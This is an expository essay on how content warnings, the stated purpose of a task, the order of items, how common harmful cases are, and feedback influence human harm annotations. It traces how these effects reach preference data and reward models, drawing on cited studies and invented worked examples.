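Before they rate anything, annotators often read a warning that the material may upset them and a sentence about what their answers are for. Both messages apply to the whole task, whereas a note about a speaker applies to a particular item. Someone about to rate the chilli-sandwich reply might read "This task contains descriptions of people getting hurt" and "Your answers will help train a safer AI". Crowd workers may have little other guidance. *Locating Risk* (2025), a study of people who design such tasks, describes crowdsourcing platforms as giving workers minimal context and little or no training.

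A content warning could change how annotators feel or how they judge an item. It could also change who judges the items, because some people may read the warning and leave.

### Feelings before and after

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled 12 studies with more than 7,000 participants. In most, researchers randomly chose who would get a warning before distressing material. The effect sizes below come from the Life in Mind website's summary of the 2022 preprint, and the study counts come from the Association for Psychological Science.

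| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning (d) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety while waiting for the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoidance of the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Comprehension | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

People who were given a warning felt more anxious while they waited for the material, but the material distressed them about as much as it distressed people who weren't warned. If this anxiety affects labels at all, it presumably affects the first few items most.

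The results of these experiments may not apply to annotation. National Elf Service's *Trigger warnings* points out that most of the studies lasted a single session and measured reactions immediately. Annotators may work through hundreds of items over several weeks, and may become desensitised. The meta-analysis also covered only warnings that the material might stir up memories or emotions connected to people's past experiences, and left out general notices such as film age ratings. A line such as "some items may be offensive" is closer to an age rating.

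### The rating itself

No published experiment appears to have measured the direct effect of content warnings on harm labels by randomly assigning annotators to see a warning or not.

The closest evidence comes from six experiments with 1,394 people in *Trigger Warnings Are Trivially Helpful* (Sanson et al., 2019). Participants read a story or watched a short film on a subject such as murder or domestic abuse, and some first saw a warning. In one experiment, participants also said how negative they expected the film to be on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.63 with a warning and 3.15 without. Yet in the five experiments that asked for a rating afterwards, warned participants judged the material slightly less negative, by 0.15 points (d = −0.14). Showing people a milder version of the same film lowered these ratings by three to four points.

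The average effect is small, but the effect on mild material may be larger. Pooling the published differences separately gives a drop of about 0.37 points for the milder films and 0.09 for the stories and the more disturbing films. The gap could be due to chance, but a contrast effect would produce the same pattern. Someone who expects a fatal crash and then sees a driver narrowly escape may find the film tame. In an annotation task, a stern warning might make the chilli suggestion look trivial while hardly changing ratings of instructions for poisoning a reservoir.

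These results may not apply to harm labels. Participants rated how negative the material was, not how harmful, and only after several minutes of other tasks. The unwarned participants also thought they were in a study of learning or writing styles, so they had no reason to expect anything unpleasant. Annotators usually know from the question that harmful material is coming, so a warning should change their expectations less.

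Warnings do seem to affect some other evaluations. *Content Warnings Reduce Aesthetic Appreciation of Visual Art* (Jones, Bridgland and Bellet) reports that effect in an experiment with 213 people. *Good Intentions, Bad Impressions* (Kokkoris, Verlegh and Fransen, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,048 people. They provided strong evidence that warnings about moral issues reduce enjoyment of art, but weaker evidence that they reduce its perceived artistic value. If harm ratings follow the same pattern, a warning would affect answers to "Does this offend you?" more than answers to "Is this offensive?"

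The wording of a warning could matter more than its presence. Annotators who read "The following replies contain harmful advice" have practically been given the label, but if the warning says "may contain", they still have to decide for themselves. A warning about physical injury may also lead annotators to look for injuries and pay less attention to insults.

### Warnings about the chatbot

A project might also warn annotators that a chatbot tends to flatter people. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings on ordinary users in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label. Another saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI, which had no detectable effect. A third saw a warning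 that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning and was also told that this can damage relationships and well-being.

| Measure | Warning about flattery (d) | Warning plus its harms (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one's own behaviour was right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
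| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The effects on trust, objectivity and reuse were statistically significant, but the effects on people's views of their own conflict were not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence on them.

That contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The effect on people's belief that they were right (−0.09) is not much smaller than the effect on perceived objectivity (−0.11). Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest. The confidence intervals for both warnings' effects on that belief extend to about −0.20, so the data don't rule out a reduction of 0.15. The evidence against an effect that large on willingness to repair the conflict is firmer, at least for the longer warning, where the interval runs from −0.12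 to +0.09.

The experiment suggests that a warning's effect on annotation depends on what annotators are asked. Suppose the chatbot tells the user that the flatmate deserves the chilli. Annotators who have read a warning about flattery might rate the chatbot as less objective and still come away thinking that the flatmate deserves it. If they are asked whether the prank is acceptable, the warning may not change many labels.

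### Who stays to rate

Advocates of warnings say they help people prepare for distressing material or avoid it. Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024), in *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, found that German students viewed warnings fairly positively, but their beliefs about the effects did not match the research well. The measured effect on avoidance is close to zero, and Bridgland and colleagues found that warnings sometimes made people more likely to engage with negative material.

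Crowd workers might be more likely to leave than participants in these experiments, since they are deciding whether to take on a long job and can often pick another task. Even a few departures could change the labels if the people who leave judge differently from those who stay.

Annotators' standards can differ widely. In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024) had three annotators decide whether passages of fan fiction needed a warning. For passages about abduction, one annotator said yes to 47% and the other two said yes to 20% each. If the annotator who said yes most often had declined to read about abduction, the average share of yes answers would have fallen from 29% to 20%.

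In an invented example, 100 annotators rate the chilli reply. Twenty of them are especially sensitive to the subject, perhaps because someone once tampered with their food. A warning about physical harm makes ten of these 20 leave, and the other 90 annotators stay.

| Annotators | Without a warning | Call the reply harmful | With a warning | Call the reply harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 20 | 18 | 10 | 9 |
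| Others | 80 | 34 | 80 | 34 |
| All | 100 | 52 (52%) | 90 | 43 (48%) |

The majority label changes from harmful to not harmful, although nobody has changed their mind. The size of the shift depends on how much the make-up of the group changes and how far apart the two kinds of annotator are:

change in average = (sensitive share after − sensitive share before) × (rate among sensitive − rate among others)

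Here that is (11.1% − 20%) × (90% − 42.5%), or about −4.2 percentage points. Replacing the ten people who left would not help if the project shows new recruits the same warning, because most of the replacements would be people the warning doesn't put off.

The example assumes more departures than the meta-analysis would predict. Even at the upper end of its interval (d = 0.21), a warning would raise avoidance from, say, 10% of people to about 14%. If four of the 100 annotators left and all four were sensitive, the share calling the reply harmful would fall only from 52% to about 50.4%. So a warning alone is unlikely to shift most labels much by causing sensitive annotators to leave, though it could still change the result of a close vote.

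Raters can also opt out item by item. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind collected judgments for its chatbot Sparrow. Raters either tried to provoke the chatbot into breaking a particular rule or read a dialogue and judged whether it had broken one. They could skip any task or rule for the sake of their well-being, without penalty. The researchers also capped the number of examples they collected for each kind of harm, and raised the caps only if raters did not report ill effects.

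After tasks involving the rules about harm, a survey asked raters how the language had affected their well-being compared with similar tasks without harmful language. Raters reported a more negative effect in 12 (2.3%) of the 533 surveys about provoking the chatbot, as did 13 (6.2%) of the 209 raters who judged dialogues. Glaese and colleagues were surprised that these figures were so low, because 62.3% of raters had reported a more negative effect in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They suggest that letting people skip tasks and mixing harmful with harmless subjects helped, but they didn't test this. Raters may also have seen harmful language less often. In pilots of the provoking task, 106 of 120 people said they had seen none.

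The skip option could bias labels as well as protect raters. In the judging task, raters read a dialogue before deciding whether to skip it, so skipping did not spare them the content. Two raters said they had skipped a dialogue about sexual content because it made them uncomfortable. If raters who skip such a dialogue are more likely than others to think it broke a rule, the labels will understate how many of the full group thought so. The survey results don't include the number of skips, so the size of any such bias is unknown. The low rates of reported harm could also be underestimates, since people who quit a task because it upset them may never have reached the survey.

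### Being told that the answers will train an AI

People who know that their answers will train an AI may answer according to how they want it to behave. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers that seem unfair, even though they lose money by doing so.

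Treiman and colleagues told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make offers. These participants insisted on fair splits more than the others did, whether or not they could benefit from the training. The researchers later invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one still held out for fairer offers, which the researchers interpret as a habit.

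*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two earlier experiments in more detail. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half labelled as coming from an AI and half from another person. The training groups saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" in each round. In the first experiment, the training group accepted fewer offers of $3 or less than the control group did (d of about 0.36, calculated from the published test statistics). In the second, one training group expected to meet the AI later, while the other knew that only other people would. Both accepted fewer low offers than the control group, with effects of about 0.6 to 0.7, and did not differ significantly from each other. Because the effect also appeared in people who didn't expect to meet the AI, self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

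Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an offer of $3 could cost them at most 15 cents.

The participants' motives are also unclear. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers didn't ask about them, and Kool said participants might not have been thinking about future consequences. The experiment may only have brought out a tendency to reject unfair offers. In the 2023 experiments, the webcam icon, which the control group never saw, may also have made people feel watched.

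In a follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to offers rather than make them. Some participants would later make offers to that AI. By accepting low offers, they could earn more immediately and teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. In three experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train AI. But rejecting the offers can't establish that on its own, because someone could think carefully and still prefer a fair AI to a few extra cents.

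None of these experiments involved harm ratings, so any effect of a stated purpose on those ratings is a conjecture, though there are reasons to think one exists. Rejecting an offer and labelling a reply harmful are both ways of objecting, and an annotator loses nothing by calling the chilli reply harmful. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) write in *BIASX* that toxicity annotators often rely on mental shortcuts. If training an AI does bring out quick, intuitive objections, it could therefore affect harm ratings too. The purpose might also remove a reason for leniency. Balagopalan and colleagues suggested that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could count against someone, but a label that only corrects a chatbot doesn't get anyone into trouble.

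The direction of the effect is harder to predict here than in the game. Most people agree that $1 out of $10 is an unfair share, but they disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be. On learning that the labels will train an AI, an annotator who worries about reckless advice might flag more replies, while one who is tired of being lectured by chatbots might flag fewer. Stating the purpose could then increase disagreement without changing the average. Saying that the labels will "train a safer AI" could add a demand effect that leads annotators to flag more. In their 2023 experiments, Treiman and colleagues didn't tell participants what the AI would learn.

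Whether such a shift is an error depends on what the developer wants to know. Annotators who know the purpose may give more useful answers about how people want a chatbot to behave, but the same answers could mislead a developer who wants to estimate how many readers would find a reply harmful in everyday life. The persistence that Treiman and colleagues found makes these aims harder to separate, because annotators who have spent a week training a safety filter might apply the same standard in a later survey of what people find offensive.

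## How earlier items change the rating of later ones

A warning sets annotators' expectations at the start, but each item they rate can change those expectations and so affect how they rate the next one. This differs from the effect of question order, which occurs among questions about a single tweet.

### Contrast, desensitisation and fatigue

*Contrast* makes an item look milder after severe items and worse after mild ones, because people judge it partly by comparison. *Desensitisation* is a weaker reaction after repeated exposure, as when the hundredth insult bothers an annotator less than the first. *Fatigue* is a loss of attention from doing the task for a long time, whatever the items contain. Each can lower the share of items that annotators label harmful as they go on, so the decline alone doesn't identify the cause, though other patterns in the data can.

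| | Depends on | Expected pattern | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Severity of recent items | Ratings fall after severe items and rise after mild ones | A run of different items |
| Desensitisation | Total harmful material seen | Ratings fall only among people who have seen a lot of it | Time away from such material |
| Fatigue | Number of items rated | Careless or repetitive answers, even on obvious items | A rest |

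A researcher could show the chilli reply to some annotators after ten severe replies and to others after ten mild ones. A difference between the two groups' ratings would point to contrast. A few blatant threats late in the task would help to detect fatigue, since a tired annotator might click past a death threat that a desensitised one should still recognise.

An earlier item can also pull the next rating towards its own, which psychologists call *assimilation*. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found clear evidence in three crowdsourced datasets that the preceding item can push a rating in either direction. Some of the apparent contrast in such data may be a version of the gambler's fallacy. Annotators who expect a balanced mix may hesitate to answer "harmful" five times in a row, however bad the fifth item is.

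In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator described a contrast effect in their own ratings. A run of very subjective texts made this person notice objectivity more, and the texts that came next usually got lower scores for subjectivity as a result. Every annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so such shifts would mostly appear as disagreement between annotators. If a project shows everyone the same order, contrast becomes a bias that all annotators share.

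### When bad cases become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found in seven studies with Harvard students that people widen a category when examples of it become rare. In the simplest study, participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end. For some participants, that share then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, these participants called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who still saw 50% blue dots kept the same standard.

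| Study | People analysed | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots became rare | More ambiguous dots called blue |
| 2 | 39 | The same, with a warning that it would happen | Same |
| 3 | 91 | The same, with instructions to be consistent for some and also a possible bonus for others | Same |
| 4 | 37 | Blue dots became rare suddenly for some, gradually for others | Same |
| 5 | 22 | Blue dots became common | Fewer ambiguous dots called blue |
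| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces became rare | More ambiguous faces called threats |
| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals became rare | More ambiguous proposals rejected |

The study of research proposals is the closest to harm annotation. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments on people. Levari and colleagues had first written 381 proposals and recruited 361 Americans to rate them on a seven-point scale, from "definitely not" to "definitely" allowed. They used the average ratings to choose 113 ethical, 80 ambiguous and 80 unethical proposals, preferring those on which raters agreed most.

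One ethical proposal asked people to list cities they would like to visit, and an unethical one asked them to lick frozen human faeces. In an ambiguous proposal, similar to the chilli prank, researchers would give people a plant, tell them it was a natural remedy for itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch.

For all participants, a third of the first 96 proposals were unethical. For half of the participants, that share stayed the same. For the others, it fell to 25%, then 17%, then 8% over the next 72 proposals, and to about 4% (roughly three proposals) for the last 72. Participants who saw fewer unethical proposals over time rejected ambiguous ones more often in the last 48 proposals than in the first 48, while the other group showed no such increase.

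Contrast explains these results much better than fatigue does. The participants with a stable mix did just as many trials without changing their standard, and the effect reversed when blue dots became more common. Desensitisation should also have made people with a stable mix more lenient towards faces or proposals as they saw more of them. They didn't become more lenient, but an hour or so of short proposals is far less exposure than weeks of abusive posts.

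Levari and colleagues tried to prevent the effect only in the colour studies. Warning participants in advance did not remove it, and neither did asking them to give the same answer if they saw a dot again or offering $10 to the five most consistent people. The bonus may have helped a little. In the statistical model, the effect was about 30% smaller with the instruction and bonus than with neither, but about 27% larger with the instruction alone. The 91 participants were spread over four conditions, and the bonus was a small chance of a small prize, so this is a weak test of what a stronger incentive could do.

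Participants also had no detailed rule to apply. An annotator who must flag all advice to tamper with food has less need to compare the chilli reply with the replies around it, so guidelines like those Röttger and colleagues tested might limit the effect. The seven studies don't test this. They are most relevant to projects that ask annotators for their own view of what is harmful.

### How comparison can move a label

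*Range-frequency theory* offers one explanation, which Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, call influential. It holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the mildest and most severe items they have seen, and partly by its rank among them. A simple version is:

judged harm = w × position in the range + (1 − w) × share of other items that are milder

The weight w determines how much the range matters. In an invented example, w is 0.5 and the chilli reply has a severity of 45 on an open-ended scale. An annotator has just seen ten other replies, the mildest of which had a severity of 5.

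| The other ten replies | Position in range | Share milder | Judged harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five milder, five worse; the worst is 95 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Nine milder, one worse at 95 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Nine milder, one worse at 200 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

If the annotator calls anything above 0.5 harmful, the label changes between the first two rows even though the reply is the same. A single extreme example might limit this change because it stretches the range and makes the chilli look milder again, as in the last row. According to Albrecht and Spektor, a 2022 paper by Levari found that extending the range of the rarer category reduced or eliminated the effect of its becoming rare.

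Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the theory fully explains the effect. They cite experiments in which it appeared when people judged women's body size but not men's. A purely statistical comparison should work the same way for both, so people's existing beliefs about a category may affect how easily its boundary moves. If that applies to harm, annotators' standards could shift for insults but not for threats.

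### When people miss the rare case

Research on airport screening and medical images has long found the opposite error, the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which volunteers searched simulated X-rays of baggage for guns and knives. They missed a much larger share of the weapons when 2% of bags contained one than when 50% did.

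In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. They separated people's ability to tell targets from other items (*sensitivity*) from how much evidence people need before saying "yes" (the *criterion*). Low prevalence had no detectable effect on sensitivity but made the criterion much stricter (g = 1.80, where g is a version of d corrected for small samples). Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Caruso and colleagues had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

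Lyu and colleagues, including Levari, tested whether feedback explains why people say "yes" too often in some experiments and too seldom in others when what they are looking for is rare. Participants judged blue and purple dots as before, but in one part they were told after each answer whether it was correct, as defined by an arbitrary boundary in the middle of the colour range. In each part, blue dots made up half of the first 200 trials and 10% of the next 400. The 51 people analysed did both parts. When blue dots became rare, they became less likely to call a given dot blue if they were getting feedback, and more likely if they weren't.

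Lyu and colleagues suggest that people watch different signals depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they may notice that they have been saying "no" a lot and wonder whether they are missing something. With feedback, they can see their mistakes, and when targets are rare, most mistakes are false alarms. For example, someone who misjudges 10% of targets and 10% of other items will make five misses and five false alarms if 50 of 100 items are targets. If only ten are targets, the same person will make one miss and nine false alarms, and so has a good reason to say "yes" less often.

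The evidence that people become stricter with feedback is firmer than the evidence that they become looser without it. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the criterion became stricter by a further 0.97 when people had feedback after every trial (confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). But in Lyu and colleagues' second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, people widened the category without feedback only if they hadn't already done the part with feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, the widening without feedback was not statistically significant. Caruso and colleagues report that in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of cancerous blood cells, neither novices nor experts significantly changed their criterion without feedback.

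Feedback on earlier items can also affect later judgments. In the skin-lesion study, where people told melanomas from harmless moles, those who received feedback while melanomas were rare remained more cautious about calling a lesion a melanoma in the next block. Similarly, if annotators practise with feedback on a set that is nearly all harmless, they may begin the real task too reluctant to label something harmful.

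### A field experiment on rare-event labelling

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested ways to reduce misses on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants looked for *blasts*, cancerous white blood cells. The researchers wanted labels for two-thirds of the images, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third were test images with known answers. Participants received feedback only on the test images, and their rank in the contest depended on their answers to these.

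The researchers randomly divided users into four groups. Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of the test images, and users either answered yes or no or used a slider to give the probability of a blast. Everyone was given the same images to label.

When 20% of the test images were blasts, individuals missed around 35–40% of the blasts among the images to be labelled. When 50% were blasts, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Changing only the feedback changed how readily they labelled an image a blast, even for images on which they received no feedback.

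The contest may have made the effect stronger. Someone who answers "no" to every image scores 80% when blasts make up 20% of the test images, but only 50% when they make up half. Even a rational participant should therefore require more evidence to answer "yes" when blasts are rarer. The experiment can't separate this response to the scoring from a bias that people would show without the contest. The distinction may not matter in practice, because both leave blasts unlabelled.

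Epping and colleagues also tried to correct the probabilities afterwards. They converted each probability p into a corrected one, f(p), using a formula with two adjustable numbers, α and β:

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

β moves all the judgments up or down on the log-odds scale, and α makes them more or less extreme. The researchers estimated both numbers from the test images, where they knew the answers. They first did this separately for each participant, then averaged nine corrected judgments per image and applied the formula again to the averages.

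The second correction mattered most. These are the results when 20% of the test images showed blasts:

| Labels from nine people | Blasts missed |
|---|---|
| Share of yes answers | 28% |
| Average of individually corrected probabilities | About 55% |
| Same average, corrected again for the group | About 9% |

Correcting individuals alone led to more misses, because the averages were still far too low. In one example dataset, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% showed blasts, yet a 50% cut-off would label them all negative. The group correction raised many of these averages above the cut-off, while false alarms stayed at around 3%.

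Models trained on the labels showed similar differences. Those trained on yes/no labels from the group with 20% blasts in its feedback missed 24% of blasts in new images. Among models trained on labels from that group, those trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest blasts. So the mix of test images can influence what the finished model misses, even though the people using it never see that mix.

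Voting is a poor remedy when misses are very common. If each person independently misses 40% of targets, a majority of three misses about 35%, but if each misses 60%, the majority misses about 65%. Epping and colleagues found that voting increased misses in earlier laboratory data. When blasts made up 10% of the images, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and larger groups missed more.

For harm annotation, the experiment supports paying attention to the test questions, but it doesn't show that half of them should be harmful. Whether a blood cell is cancerous is a matter of fact, while the "known answer" about the chilli reply is a decision by the project. Extra false alarms can also outnumber the real cases when harm is very rare. In the *HATEDAY* sample described earlier, about 0.7% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, 10,000 tweets would include about 70 hateful ones, and raising the false-alarm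 rate from 3% to 10% would wrongly flag nearly 700 more tweets. Balanced feedback could therefore help annotators find more hate speech but make estimates of its prevalence worse.

### Position and exposure in hate-speech annotation

Direct evidence on harm labels is more limited. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck and colleagues reanalysed tweet labels collected by Kern and colleagues and found the slight decline in flagging during a task mentioned earlier.

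A gradual decline looks more like fatigue or desensitisation than contrast. Contrast might lower ratings after the first few severe tweets, but if severe and mild tweets are spread evenly through the task, the effect should then level off, not keep growing until the last of up to 50 tweets. Position alone can't distinguish fatigue from desensitisation, because an annotator on the fortieth tweet has both worked longer and read more abuse than one on the fifth. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare annotators who had rated the same number of tweets but seen different amounts of abuse.

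Repetition could also have contributed in the layouts where annotators went through the same tweets twice, since *True and Moral by Repetition* notes that repetition can change how people judge the ethics of facts and events.

Models used in place of human raters are also influenced by neighbouring items if they rate several at once. *Judged in Company* (2026) found that model judges' verdicts, including those on hate-speech comments, depend on which other items are in the same batch. Unlike a person, a model can rate each item with no memory of the others, if each is in a separate prompt.

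Annotators' ratings also vary with their experiences before the task. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The odds of rating a comment toxic were 0.78 times as high for people who had witnessed toxic content online as for people who had not, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of such content as for people who had not. Both figures control for demographics and the other measured opinions and experiences. If each comparison group rated 30% of comments toxic, witnesses would rate about 25% toxic and targets about 39%.

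Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have witnessed abuse may rate new comments more leniently because they compare them with worse ones they remember, or because they have become desensitised. People who have been targets may rate more strictly because they empathise more with whoever a comment could hurt. But these findings are correlations, so they don't show that witnessing abuse makes people lenient or that being attacked makes them strict. People who tolerate rough language may spend more time on sites where they see a lot of it.

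Participants answered the questions about their experiences after rating the comments, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may have affected those answers. Someone who had just called many comments toxic might be quicker to remember having been a target, which would exaggerate the figure of 1.48. That person should also be quicker to report having witnessed toxic content, so this effect is a less likely explanation for the 0.78.

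## Effects on preference data and reward models

Most of the experiments described so far measured labels on single items. Chatbot developers also collect preference data by having annotators compare two replies to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train reward models, which then guide the chatbot's training. Comparing two replies protects the data from only some effects of the annotation instrument.

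### What cancels in a comparison

Most RLHF methods assume that people choose between replies according to the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Each reply has a hidden score, its reward R, and the chance that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 0.4 raises the chance for the higher-reward response to 60%, and a difference of 1.1 raises it to 75%. Developers train a reward model by searching for the rewards that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable.

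In an invented example, A is the chilli-sandwich reply and B suggests writing a name on the food. Two changes to the question have very different effects:

| Version of the question | R(A) | R(B) | Difference | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Lowers both replies by 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Lowers only A by 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 40% |

The common shift can push an item over the cut-off when annotators rate it alone, but it cancels out when they compare two replies. The specific shift remains, and in the last row it flips the majority label, so a reward model trained on these choices would learn to score B above A. If a project used the first and last versions equally often, 50% of its annotators would choose A, and the reward model would learn that the replies are equally good, although neither group was evenly split.

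A frame that sounds general can still change the reward of only one reply. Suppose annotators judge a reply by its helpfulness minus its harm, with the harm multiplied by a weight. The chilli reply has a helpfulness of 1.6 and a harm of 0.8, and the other reply has a helpfulness of 0.6 and no harm. A weight of 0.75 gives the rewards in the first row. An instruction to "keep safety in mind" that raises the weight to 1.75 gives those in the last row. The chilli reply's reward falls from 1.0 to 0.2, while the other reply's stays at 0.6 because its harm is zero.

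### Ratings of similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues, who applied the ideas of non-attitudes and constructed preferences to AI training, looked for unstable judgments in two existing datasets. In *PluriHarms* people rated the harmfulness of prompts, and in PRISM they rated chatbots' replies. The researchers found pairs of very similar items rated by the same annotator, and called the ratings inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart on a scale of about 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), as were 240 of 673 in *PluriHarms* (36%).

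One PRISM annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same friendly greeting three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. In 44 cases the prompt, reply and chatbot were all identical. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, based on their reading of the content. They reasoned that nobody could hold a real preference about a greeting, so they counted every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude.

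The evidence on framing comes from seven pairs of *PluriHarms* prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the pairs equivalent:

| Subject of both prompts | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
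| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| All three | 16.7% | | |

For training, average ratings matter more than extreme cases, such as the annotator who gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. More than a fifth of annotators changed their rating of the app prompt by over 30 points, but some raised it and others lowered it, so the average hardly changed. More annotators would reduce that kind of noise. Only the reactor prompts show a shift that would remain after averaging, and it is about 15 points.

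The wordings may also not be equivalent. One reactor prompt asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity" while ignoring alarms. The other asks for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown, which some readers might take for a question about efficiency. One of the app prompts rules out exploiting the weaknesses, and the other asks for detailed steps. The Goldman Sachs prompts ask for different facts and are equivalent only in being harmless.

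The overall rates of inconsistency are harder to interpret. In the other four *PluriHarms* pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher rating, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. By the definitions in their appendix, annotators rated the expected prompt clearly higher in 106 cases. The 240 "inconsistent" pairs include these cases, although the researchers' own framing analysis counts them as consistent. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, so some of the other inconsistencies may reflect differences between the replies. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold lists 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent.

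A small survey adds little evidence. Fifteen people rated two pairs of reworded harm prompts. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the pairs, and the shift was significant for one pair. But only two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more, and they would have had to change their ratings enormously to produce an average shift that large.

### Does removing inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

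Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they sorted the *PluriHarms* prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in random sets of the same annotator's ratings, so a lower ratio meant more consistent ratings. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient.

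This ratio measures how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, not across repeated ratings of the same prompt. The variation may simply show that they distinguish mild cases from severe ones. People who rate near the top of the scale can therefore look consistent because they give mild and severe prompts similar ratings. Suppose half of the prompts are harmless, and two annotators both rate these 0. The first rates every harmful prompt 100, while the second rates the milder half of them 40 and the rest 100. On a theme with equal numbers of mild and severe prompts, the first has a ratio of 0 and the second about 0.5. Their average ratings over all prompts are 50 and 35. This reproduces the reported pattern even if both annotators would give the same ratings a month later.

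The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. According to the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above the midpoint. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. *PluriHarms* has 150 prompts, so 17 would be 11%. The two counts together would be 18.7%, which suggests that the 18.6% figure may combine both comparisons. Removing a random half of the annotators would also change some close verdicts, but the published results don't include that control.

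Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate several of these objections. They compared annotators with their own random baseline to control for differences in how people use the scale, although this doesn't solve the problem in the example above. They say that other thresholds for inconsistency gave similar results, and that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. They argue that a better statistical model couldn't correct for the noise, because a non-attitude contains no preference to recover and errors biased in one direction don't average out. But they acknowledge that a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, that seven pairs is a small number, and that nobody has shown that filtering annotators this way improves a reward model.

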